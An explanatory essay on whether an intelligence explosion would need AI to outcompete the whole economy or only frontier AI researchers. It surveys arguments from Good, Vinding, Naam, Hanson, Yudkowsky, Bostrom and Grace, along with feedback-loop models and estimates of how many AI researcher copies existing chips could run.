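# Does an intelligence explosion require AI to outcompete all of humanity, or only AI researchers?

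## The two claims and how to judge between them

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI itself, in which years of advances happen in months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense and contrasts it with the rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years. Writers have long disagreed about what it would take to start one. Some think AI would first have to contribute more to its own progress than the whole human economy does. Others think AI would only have to surpass the few thousand people who do frontier AI research, meaning research on the most capable systems of the day.

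### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, which for a little more money could reach the level of "the baby Newton and better". People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. At that point, which he guessed would come in 1978, Good expected "explosive" development in science, far faster than ever before.

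The standard form of the argument came three years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this conclusion also requires the process to repeat, which Good left implicit. Each machine has to build a successor that is better than itself at building machines.

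Good's definition fixes how clever the machine is, but not how much work it has to replace. Read literally, the phrase "any man" compares the machine with people one at a time, but no single person designs a frontier AI system. If only one copy could run, a machine slightly better than the best engineer alive would add one excellent engineer to a company that already employs many. To take over the design of its successors, the machine might have to beat a whole profession working together, or everyone whose work AI progress rests on, including the people who make chips and run power stations.

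The machine's side of the comparison is just as loosely defined. Good remarked in 1962 that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or many. The useful comparison is therefore between all the AI systems working on AI and a specified group of humans. AI *outcompetes* that group when those systems together contribute more to AI progress than the group does.

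### The two claims

The **whole-economy claim** is that an intelligence explosion requires AI to outcompete all the people and machines that AI progress depends on. On this view, surpassing AI researchers alone would bring a limited gain, because progress would soon stall for lack of chips, energy and other things that researchers don't supply.

**The AI-researcher claim** is that an intelligence explosion requires AI to outcompete only AI researchers. AI would then write better AI software for existing chips, and the improved AI would do still better research.

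The philosopher Magnus Vinding states the first claim clearly in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He doubts that human software engineers are the main obstacle to better machines. Even if they were, he argues, a sudden millionfold increase in the number of agents writing software would soon make hardware production and energy the main obstacles, and removing those would require advancing the entire economy. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

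Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a related position that he attributes, without confirmation, to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, any single AI is insignificant next to an economy of more than seven billion people, so for some time the world economy will contribute more to AI research than any one AI contributes to its own improvement. This is a good reply to the idea of a lone machine rewriting itself, but a much weaker reply to the case that present-day defenders of the AI-researcher claim have in mind, in which a company runs millions of copies of a system at once.

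The best-known slogan for the view that AI only needs to outcompete AI researchers comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in chapter II of *Situational Awareness*, "From AGI to Superintelligence" (2024): "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He grants that robotics may stay hard and that automating biology may require a lot of manual lab work. AI research needs neither robotics nor manual lab work, because the job consists of reading the literature, thinking of questions, running experiments on a computer, interpreting the results and starting again.

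Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state the claim more carefully in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine freezing the world's stock of computing hardware once AI can do all of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, and ask whether software progress alone would then keep accelerating. If it would, the result is a *software-driven* intelligence explosion. They expect hardware to keep growing in reality, which would only make an explosion more likely, but they hold it fixed to isolate the feedback loop in which better AI software speeds up further software progress.

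Both sides can agree that AI progress depends on the wider economy in the sense that it would stop without electricity. They disagree about whether the economy's contribution has to *grow* before AI progress can accelerate. A laboratory may be unable to work without its chips and still not need more of them every month. Someone might also take a position between the two claims, for instance that AI must outcompete AI researchers and the chip industry, but not farmers or nurses.

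### How developers make a frontier AI system

*When AI builds itself* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work of developing AI into research and engineering. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training.

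The work usually starts with an idea for a change, such as a different internal structure for the model or a better way to select the text it learns from. Someone turns the idea into code and tries it on small models, which need little compute (computing hardware and its use) and give some indication of how the change will perform at full size. Changes that do well in these tests go into a training run, in which very many chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. According to Chan and colleagues, a frontier run can take three months or more. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, and developers add *scaffolding*, the surrounding program that lets a model use a web browser or work through a long task in steps. Every stage uses compute and electricity. Running the finished model also uses both, which matters here because an AI researcher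 is itself a model that has to be run.

*Software* in this debate means nearly everything in that process except the chips and their power supply. It includes the ideas, the code, the training methods, the scaffolding and the organisation of the research. Experiments and training runs involve both software and hardware, since designing them counts as software and carrying them out uses hardware. Data is also hard to classify. Eth and Davidson group using *more* data with using more compute, but count techniques for obtaining *better* data as software. Chan and colleagues list better data, including data that AI systems generate, among software advances.

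Progress can come from more compute or from better software. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and the extra compute took it from babble to coherent conversation and working code. As for software, OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the research group Epoch estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. These are *efficiency* improvements, which give the same performance for less compute. *Capability* improvements, which let a system do something its predecessors could not, are harder to measure, and Eth and Davidson suspect that they matter more.

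All such figures come from years in which compute was also growing fast. Chan and colleagues note that some software advances help mainly at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore be due to hardware growth, and software might improve more slowly if the stock of chips were fixed.

Software progress also feeds back into AI research faster than hardware progress does. A company can use a better model for AI research almost as soon as it exists, but it can't use a better chip until the necessary factories and data centres are built, which takes years. This is the main reason the AI-researcher claim concerns software.

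### Why a feedback loop may speed up, hold steady or fade

A technology can help to improve itself without causing runaway growth. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, which designs its microprocessors on computers that get faster as its microprocessors do. Faster chips allow better simulations and let design software take over more of the engineers' work, which improves the next chips. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. The example is enough to show that a feedback loop doesn't guarantee runaway growth, but it is weaker evidence about AI research, because Intel's computers never replaced the hundreds of people who work on each chip design. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because, as AI takes over a growing share of the work, each advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

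Yudkowsky illustrates the possible outcomes with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi supervised in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron gave rise to an average of *k* new neutrons. A burst of neutrons dies away if *k* is below 1, stays the same size if *k* is exactly 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. In Fermi's pile, *k* reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent, but the example does show that the outcome of a process can depend heavily on which side of a threshold it falls.

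In AI research two forces pull against each other. Better software lets more or cleverer AI researchers run on the same chips, which speeds up discovery. Meanwhile the easy discoveries get used up. Suppose AI already does all the research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months:

- If the next doubling is so much harder that even the enlarged workforce needs eight months for it, and the one after that takes longer again, progress fades.
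- If the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, every doubling takes six months. Software quality then grows exponentially, which is fast, but the pace never changes.
- If each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the first four take about 16 months instead of 24, and the fifth takes less than two. Progress accelerates.

Economists express the balance between the two forces as a single number, the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, and even then the acceleration cannot last forever, because any computer has physical limits. An intelligence explosion needs it to last long enough to pack years of progress into months.

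A one-off speed-up is different from an intelligence explosion. If AI assistants tripled human researchers' productivity but raised it no further, AI would improve faster than before without the pace continuing to increase. Ord lists this as one possible result of self-improvement, along with an explosion and a quick fizzle. Faster research inside an AI company therefore does not by itself show that an explosion has begun.

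### What hangs on the answer

If the AI-researcher claim is right, an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies while the rest of the economy looks much the same. Anthropic makes a similar point: AI that builds its successors would not immediately change how factories produce goods, how societies organise themselves or how markets work. Even a very intelligent AI could not find out this year what a drug does over decades of use. Ordinary economic statistics would therefore give poor warning of an explosion, and a stable labour market would not be evidence against one. Companies' internal figures would be more informative, such as the share of research that AI does and the rate at which software improves. Outsiders may not see these figures, because companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a great deal of automation could happen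 out of view.

If AI only has to outcompete AI researchers, the explosion would probably also come sooner. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI R&D before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and promises a large competitive advantage. On the whole-economy claim, AI would first have to transform chip-making, construction and energy supply, which would be hard to miss.

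Which claim is right also matters for policy. Eth and Davidson observe that most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, either by tracking chips or by requiring safety tests for systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. In a software-driven explosion, these thresholds would quickly go out of date because developers would get far more capability from the same machines. But if every round of improvement needs more chips, regulators could still control the pace by controlling chips.

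### What a judge of the question has to check

Each claim depends on facts about how AI progress works, because neither follows from the definition of an intelligence explosion. It makes sense to take them in this order.

1. What AI progress depends on outside the laboratory. The more of it comes from chips, power and money, the stronger the whole-economy claim starts out. Here the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of *crossover*, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from the system itself, helps to say what AI would have to overtake.
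2. How many people do frontier AI research, and how many AI systems of equal skill could run on existing chips. If the second number is not far larger than the first, the AI-researcher claim fails early.
3. Whether the enlarged workforce finds improvements faster than improvements get harder to find.
4. Whether compute holds the researchers back. A million new researchers who have to queue for the same chips to test their ideas may achieve little more than the old ones did, and long training runs could set a minimum time for each round.
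5. What happens while AI can do only part of the research. The tasks left to humans may set the pace for everything else.
6. How much of the rest of the economy has to take part, and when. Software might start an explosion that only new chip factories and power stations could sustain, in which case each claim would be right about a different stage.
7. How close AI now is to outcompeting AI researchers. This matters for the date under either claim, but under the AI-researcher claim it is the measurement to watch.

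## Trace what AI progress depends on outside the laboratory

An AI company writes its own software but gets nearly everything else from outside. Nvidia designs many of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the circuits. Utilities supply the electricity, investors and customers supply the money, and a large part of humanity wrote the text that language models learn from. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software feedback loop from one in chip technology, where AI could design better chips, and one in chip production, where AI and robots could build more of them.

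Each supplier has suppliers of its own. A famous economics essay explains that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because the work involves so many trades, and Vinding thinks this is even truer of advanced technology. This supports the whole-economy claim, because if AI progress has thousands of necessary inputs, taking over one of them, even a very important one, may not speed it up much.

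### Companies that already improve themselves

Ramez Naam argued in 2010, in a passage Vinding quotes at length, that superhuman intelligences already exist. They consist of people working together with software and vast online stores of knowledge, and they advance technology in ways that no unaided person could. Some also improve themselves, as Intel does when it designs its chips on computers that contain its chips, yet none has undergone an intelligence explosion. Google's revenue, workforce and stock of servers all grew by smaller percentages as the company got bigger, and Naam says the same is true of Intel and most technology companies of a reasonable size.

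Company growth is a poor measure of technical progress, though. A firm can run out of new customers while its products improve as fast as ever. Intel's chips improved exponentially for decades while the company matured. So the example doesn't show that the technology must slow down.

Vinding adds that even a giant company is a tiny part of the world economy and depends on it completely. Because of this dependence, the million times as many software workers in his thought experiment would run short of chips and energy, then have to wait for the economy to supply more.

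A lot depends on when that limit arrives. The whole-economy claim would be right if the new workers only doubled what the existing chips could do before chips became scarce. But if they managed a thousandfold improvement within a year, the intelligence explosion would be over by then. Vinding says only that the limits would emerge "soon". Depending on chips and energy is also far from depending on the entire economy, since AI might take over a few industries well before the rest.

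### Falling growth rates

The thought experiment reflects a general view of what drives technology. Vinding rejects a model in which individual thinking ability is by far the main limit on progress, so that the economy starts doubling within months or weeks once machines surpass people at enough kinds of thinking. He prefers a model in which human thinking is one bottleneck among many, alongside things like scientific instruments, materials and ways of harvesting energy. Machines that think better than people would then keep progress roughly on its existing trend.

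His main evidence is historical. Computers have been superhuman at calculation since about 1950 and do more of the work of science and engineering every decade. He argues that growth should have sped up if thinking were the main bottleneck. Instead, world economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Growth in energy use, which tracks economic output closely, slowed as well. The fastest supercomputers fell a factor of ten below their 1993–2013 trend, and improvements in processor clock speeds, storage costs and computations per unit of energy also slowed. Many older technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors and pumps, for example, already work at around 90% efficiency.

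Vinding also notes that world output has doubled about three times since 1960, yet growth is slower now than it was then. In earlier history, he says, three doublings always brought faster growth. The three between 600 BC and 1715, for example, led up to the Industrial Revolution.

Vinding calls each of these observations weak evidence but finds them fairly compelling together. Some of them have other explanations. World population growth fell from about 2% a year to a little over 1% in the same decades, which accounts for part of the economic slowdown. Calculation is also an odd test case, because a computer that multiplies a billion times faster than a person still needs someone to decide what to multiply. Vinding accepts that an explosion might begin only when AI surpasses people at the right skills, such as strategic planning or writing code. He doubts it because he thinks the sophistication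 of existing hardware limits the production of better hardware, and better planning would not change that.

The hardware trends are the most relevant of Vinding's figures, but they can support either side. Compute for AI grew quickly while the supercomputer trend was weakening, partly because developers bought many more chips. This supports Vinding's model insofar as the growth came from spending rather than ingenuity, but it also counts against the model because a slowdown in one measure of hardware did not slow AI.

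### Naam's argument in 2026

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, grants that AI is already helping to improve itself and asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. He estimates from the best current data that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

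Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This fits Vinding's picture well, since an enormous increase in one input brought a small increase in useful work. But we can't tell from these figures what was scarce. It could have been chips for the experiments, the researchers' own attention, or good uses for the extra text.

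Naam's explanation is diminishing returns, which he thinks would persist even if AI did all the research and coding. This objection differs from Vinding's because it would count against the AI-researcher claim even if laboratories had all the chips and power they wanted. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) summarizes Naam as arguing that diminishing returns make faster progress require exponentially more of other resources, such as compute and money. The two objections overlap here, because someone outside the laboratory has to provide those resources.

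### Could a small team outgrow the world?

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that would repeatedly use its tools to improve those same tools, until it could more or less take over the world. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up their own development.

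Engelbart foresaw much of what computer tools would look like, but he didn't take over the world. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson doubts that a few missing ideas were the reason, and suggests that even travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference to Engelbart. Effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use them. Small teams have sometimes gained power suddenly, but Hanson couldn't recall one that did it by improving its own tools.

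Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, describes the scenario he rejects in more detail. A small team with a single AI system and tiny resources finds a big innovation in the system's design, which quickly leads to related innovations. Within days to months, the AI is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together. Hanson says this looks like "a super-villain comic book plot" and gives fifteen reasons for doubt. Several concern where progress comes from. He argues that high-level design has mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, that new designs are increasingly rare, that better algorithms seem to follow better hardware, and that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress.

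Not all of these reasons have held up well. Shortly before the transformer appeared in 2017, Hanson wrote that new designs were becoming rare. His point about hardware has held up better, since the transformer helps mainly at large scale. At the time, a reader complained that Hanson's sources support his assertions less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser "definitely" agreed.

Hanson is also arguing against a narrower claim than the AI-researcher claim, namely that a lone team could start with almost nothing and end up stronger than the world economy. A present-day AI company starts with a large share of the world's best chips, and an intelligence explosion in the sense used here requires only that AI progress accelerates dramatically. That acceleration doesn't have to come from one brilliant discovery. A million AI researchers might find the thousands of small insights that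 Hanson says tools need. They would have more trouble replacing the people who use the tools, because some insights come only from seeing how a tool fails in a hospital or a factory.

### Yudkowsky's test for a strong feedback loop

Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to the examples of Intel and Engelbart in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After hearing about compound interest, the friend buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, then goes back to spending his whole income, including the $500. His income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If he had started with $100,000 in bonds paying 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would have grown by 4% a year indefinitely.

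Yudkowsky proposes measuring a loop's strength by changing an input and seeing how much the output changes. For the investor, this would mean giving him an unexpected $10,000 and seeing how much his future income rises. For Intel, it would mean giving the engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they can't copy the design. Yudkowsky guesses that the next doubling of chip performance would then take perhaps 17 months instead of 18. With computers ten years out of date, it might take 19. Intel's engineers use computers, but he doesn't think computing power is what limits the speed of their work.

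Yudkowsky acknowledges that he didn't work at Intel. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would just link many old machines together. Neither had figures from the company. If his guess is roughly right, we can learn little from Intel about a case in which the researchers themselves run on the chips.

Yudkowsky then works through such a case, in which the engineers are *uploads*, human minds running as software, and each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of their own working time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes nine months by an outside clock, and the one after that four and a half. The infinite series of doublings takes 36 months in total. In symbols, if *y* is the time the engineers have experienced and chip speed grows as *e^y*, then *dy/dt* = *e^y*. The solution,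 *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), becomes infinite at the finite time *C*. If the engineers were given chips from six doublings ahead, they would make progress 64 times as fast.

No real process becomes infinite, and Yudkowsky says the scenario is unrealistic in other ways too. If chips stopped improving for ten years of the engineers' time, and the engineers were running 64 times as fast as people, the stall would last about two months in ordinary time. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest economic growth models include. Yudkowsky accepted that most self-improving programs would not take off, since a loop can stall whenever its output stops rising.

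Yudkowsky also runs the whole population on the chips, not just the researchers. That includes the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories, and he assumes that robots speed up too. If only the chip designers ran faster, they would spend most of their time waiting for factories. His example is a good answer to the claim that Intel already shows what self-improvement can do, but it doesn't show that speeding up researchers alone would be enough. The argument that it would be enough relies on software, which nobody has to manufacture.

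### Bostrom's crossover

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines the speed of a system's improvement as *optimisation power* (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by *recalcitrance* (how hard the system is to improve). At first, nearly all the effort comes from outside the system. The system contributes more as it gets more capable, until at *crossover* it contributes most of the effort. From then on, the effort rises with the system's own ability.

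Bostrom thinks the effort will also rise before crossover, because a human-level AI would attract a lot of interest and investment. J. Storrs Hall, a reader of Muehlhauser's page, saw this as its own feedback loop, in which better results attract money and the money buys better results. Hall compared it to aviation, which had almost no funding before 1910 but offered scheduled international passenger flights by the end of the 1920s.

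Katja Grace, who led a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares research funding with progress in renewable energy in her notes *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Public funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little relationship between that funding and various measures of progress. Some of the progress curves were almost straight. This is one example and she didn't look into it further, but it is a reason not to assume that outside money reliably speeds up progress.

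Her main criticism is of Bostrom's argument for crossover. She says he gives reasons to expect more effort, but that these are very far from showing that a project will "rival the world in producing useful inputs for it". Projects in every field often attract more effort without coming close to rivaling the world. For one project to take over the world, either its effort must grow by an unusual amount or its crossover must be unusually near, and she finds Bostrom's arguments too vague to establish either. She doesn't say that his conclusion is false.

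Grace also doubts that an AI would still have easy gains available when it reached human level. Bostrom suggests that it might improve rapidly by reading the whole internet, but Grace asks why developers wouldn't already have had weaker systems read it. As she expected, language models were trained on much of the internet while they were still far less capable than people.

Grace illustrates crossover with Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster. Its employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5% of their working time, so they save 0.05% of their time and Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google gets back only one two-hundredth of its original improvement, so this figure means something quite different from the 1.0006 in Fermi's nuclear pile, despite the resemblance. A 10% improvement in everything Google does would make its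 employees nearly 10% more productive only if Google also drove their cars, organised their thoughts and so on. Grace would then say that Google had reached crossover.

Bostrom defines crossover by who does the work of improving the system, while Grace prefers to define it by whether a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. An AI that did all the research at an AI company would have passed crossover on a narrow reading of Bostrom's definition. It might still be far from crossover on Grace's, because other people would be making the chips and electricity. Bostrom's diagram puts crossover before the point at which a single AI is as capable as all of human civilisation, which makes sense if the outsiders whose work the AI must exceed are only a small part of humanity.

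### A model of two projects

Grace uses two imaginary projects to show the difference outside help makes. Both start at a tenth of the world's size and grow at the same pace. One makes all its own inputs, while the other at first gets most of its inputs from the world. Grace describes the model in words, so the equations below are a reconstruction. They add the assumptions that growth starts at 10% a year and that the world stays the same size.

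Let *x* be the size of a project, meaning how much it can contribute to its own improvement, and let the world's size be 1. The growth rate of the self-sufficient project is proportional to its own size. It starts at 10% a year when *x* = 0.1, so the growth rate is simply equal to *x*:

*dx/dt* = *x* · *x*, which gives *x* = 1/(10 − *t*).

For the project with outside help, the growth rate is proportional to its own size plus the world's, *x* + 1. To start at 10% a year it must equal (*x* + 1)/11:

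*dx/dt* = *x*(*x* + 1)/11, which gives *x*/(*x* + 1) = *e*^(*t*/11)/11.

Putting *x* = 1 into this solution gives crossover at *t* = 11 ln 5.5, or about 19 years. The project's size becomes infinite at *t* = 11 ln 11, or about 26 years.

| | Makes all its own inputs | Gets help from the world |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles in size | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| Equals the world in size | 9 years | 18.8 years |
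| Reaches ten times the world's size | 9.9 years | 25.3 years |
| Becomes infinite | 10 years | 26.4 years |
| Growth rate on equalling the world | 100% a year | 18% a year |

Both projects start at the same pace, but the one with help falls behind because ten-elevenths of its starting pace comes from a world that isn't growing. When it doubles in size, its total inputs rise by only about 9%. The self-sufficient project is past crossover from the beginning, so doubling its size doubles its growth rate.

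The helped project's growth rate rises only from 10% to 18% in the first 19 years. This would look fairly ordinary to an observer, but the model breaks down less than eight years later. This weakens Vinding's argument from trends, because we should expect a long record of steady growth before crossover whether or not an explosion follows. But the model also supports Grace's criticism, since most of the time is spent reaching crossover.

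How long that takes depends heavily on which outsiders we count, and the whole-economy claim and the AI-researcher claim differ on this point. If the project starts at a thousandth of the world's size instead of a tenth, still growing at 10% a year, it needs about 62 years to reach crossover and 69 to become infinite. If the only outsiders who count contribute as much as the project does at the start, the project begins at crossover and becomes infinite after about 14 years.

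The model leaves out diminishing returns, which would slow both projects and could prevent the explosion. It also adds a project's own contribution to the world's as if they were interchangeable, but more programming can't replace a power station. If the project needs more of some input that it can't make itself, becoming larger than the world in other respects won't help.

### Why AI may differ from earlier tools

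Search engines, design software and Engelbart's inventions each did a small and fairly fixed part of the work of improving themselves. However good Google's search engine became, it could never save employees more than the 0.5% of their time they spent searching. Those who argue that AI need only outcompete AI researchers reply that AI's share of AI R&D is large and rising. By Grace's arithmetic, a 10% improvement in a tool would save about 5% of the total effort if the tool does half the work, and about 10% if it does all of it.

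Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. Smith reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic, though he notes that METR relied on non-public data. The long record of weak feedback from earlier tools is therefore poor evidence about AI, whose share of the work keeps growing.

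The reply covers only the work inside the laboratory, however. AI could do all of that and still produce none of the chips. Whether this matters depends on whether progress needs more chips or only the existing supply. Vinding notes that if combustion engines or telecommunications had vanished in 1950, economic growth would have turned negative. He is surely right, but doubling the number of engines might have done very little. To learn what limits progress, we have to ask what happens when an input *increases*, as Yudkowsky does with Intel's computers. Vinding uses his thought experiment to make the fair point that the answer can change over time. Extra researchers may speed up progress a great deal at first but hardly at all once chips are the scarce input.

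### What the whole-economy claim has to assume

For an intelligence explosion to require AI to outcompete everyone that AI progress depends on, all of the following have to be true:

- AI progress can accelerate only if the supply of chips, power and other outside inputs grows.
- Better software can't make up for a fixed stock of chips. The assumption fails if, for example, AI researchers learn to get the same knowledge from much smaller experiments.
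- The shortage arrives early, before software improvements have packed years of progress into months.
- The outside inputs depend on so much of the economy that AI can't expand them quickly by taking over a few industries. If this assumption fails and the others hold, the truth lies between the two claims.

The historical case for the claim also depends on the assumption that companies and tools that did a small part of their own improvement are a good guide to AI that does most of it.

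## Count the AI researchers and the copies that could replace them

People who think AI only needs to outcompete AI researchers start by comparing the small number of people who write AI software with the many AI systems that could join them. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said people still did the work of designing chips and AI software, using computers as tools. Once AI can do that work, he argued, doubling the number of computers also doubles the number of workers.

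Better software reaches researchers sooner than better hardware, and Shulman points out that it can also run on every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. Suppose a company replaces a quarter of its chips each year. A chip design twice as good would add 25% to its computing power by the end of the first year of deliveries. Software twice as efficient would double what the company gets from its chips as soon as the company installs it.

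Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that automating AI research "is all it takes to kick off extraordinary feedback loops". He thinks AI can learn the job because some of the biggest advances of the past decade were simple. One was to add a layer's input back to its output, and another basically fixed a mistake in an earlier study of how models improve with size. This is some evidence that AI could do the work, but even simple ideas may have taken years to find.

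### How many people do the work

The number of AI researchers depends on who counts as one. In 2023 Shulman estimated that DeepMind had about a thousand people, OpenAI a few hundred and Anthropic fewer. With the other big laboratories, his total was thousands or tens of thousands. He wanted to count only people who develop new methods, not those who tidy up data for one business. Chan and colleagues say frontier companies employed thousands of researchers in 2026.

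The table compares the sizes of several groups to the world population of 8.3 billion. Where a source gives only a range, the table uses a round number within it.

| Group | People | Share of humanity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those behind most frontier software progress, 2024 | 1,000 | 1 in 8.3 million | Situational Awareness |
| Researchers at frontier companies, 2026 | 5,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | Chan and colleagues |
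| Nvidia's chip designers and TSMC's staff, 2023 | 100,000 | 1 in 83,000 | Patel |
| Everyone doing AI software research of any kind, 2025 | 300,000 | 1 in 28,000 | Forethought |

Together, the four groups make up about one in 20,000 people. So even if AI had to surpass much of the chip industry as well as the researchers, it would need to surpass only a tiny fraction of humanity.

A small group isn't necessarily easy to replace, though. Tens of thousands of academics contribute little to frontier systems. Aschenbrenner thinks this is partly because only a few thousand of them are comparable to researchers at the companies, and until recently most worked on something other than language models. They also don't know the details of how companies train their systems, so they can't tell which problems matter. Automated researchers inside a company would have that knowledge from the start.

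### How many copies the chips could run

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated for Forethought that the chips needed to train one could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected this to reach many millions of copies within a few years as models grew.

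A rough calculation gives a similar number. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the finished model. If a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, its chips process about two million tokens a second, so they could run the finished model at about six million tokens a second. That is enough for about 450,000 copies, each producing ten words (about 13 tokens) a second. The real number would be lower, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training on it.

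Chan and colleagues start from the chips that run models instead. Their estimate has three steps:

1. OpenAI alone has enough of this computing power to generate about 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens a day.
2. On a set of AI research tasks from METR, models wrote an average of 500,000 (5 × 10⁵) tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues take this as the number of tokens in one researcher's working day.
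3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million (2 × 10⁷) researchers.

They think the second number could be wrong by about a factor of ten either way. OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million researchers if a day's research takes 5 million tokens, or 200 million if it takes 50,000. This is why they say "at least millions" in their main text.

The first number matters just as much. OpenAI's customers use a lot of its computing power, and if the company kept only a tenth for research, 20 million would become 2 million. The result would fall by another factor of ten if an expert-level system needed ten times as much computing power to run as today's systems. With all three problems at once, the company would still have the equivalent of 20,000 researchers. A fourth tenfold error in the same direction would bring the number down to 2,000, below the human workforce.

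The second step is the weakest. The models wrote half a million tokens in up to eight hours, but they may not have achieved what an expert would have in that time. Eth and Davidson note that AI could beat human experts at some AI research tasks when both had two hours, but that people did better with more time. If a model needed several attempts, or a much longer chain of reasoning, to do each hour of an expert's work, the right number of tokens would be higher.

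In an extreme example from Forethought, the first systems able to automate AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, about as many as the companies already employ. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency to improve soon afterwards. They estimate that it would double every six months, so a thousandfold improvement would take five years. Chan and colleagues cite a faster trend, in which the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. At those rates, a thousandfold drop in price would take between one and three years.

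### Why the estimates differ

Aschenbrenner reached 100 million researchers with a different calculation. He expected AI companies to have tens of millions of chips by 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour to run. At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. That gives the equivalent of nearly 200 million people working day and night, and he halved this to leave chips for experiments.

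Much of the gap between his estimate and Chan and colleagues' comes from how they measure a day's work. At 100 tokens a minute, a person gets through 48,000 tokens in eight hours, about a tenth of what METR's test runs used. With this figure, Chan and colleagues' method would give about 200 million researchers, the top of their range. Their measure is better for this purpose because the chips have to generate every token the model uses, even if a person would think in far fewer words.

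Chan and colleagues adapted their method from Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), who found in the Epoch AI article *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. The article also gives a figure of 7 million, but each of those workers could do only part of a job, so they would not be equivalent to 7 million researchers.

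All these estimates also depend on how much it costs to run a more capable system. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models. Aschenbrenner explains why this could be true. Suppose *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency, rises 100-fold, with chips and software each contributing a factor of ten. Under a standard rule for choosing a model's size, the model should then be about ten times larger, which makes each token ten times as expensive. If the software improvement also cuts the cost per token tenfold, the two effects cancel. He adds that GPT-4 in 2024 cost less per token than GPT-3 had at its release. But an AI researcher could still cost more to run even if the price per token stays the same, since newer models often do better by using more tokens.

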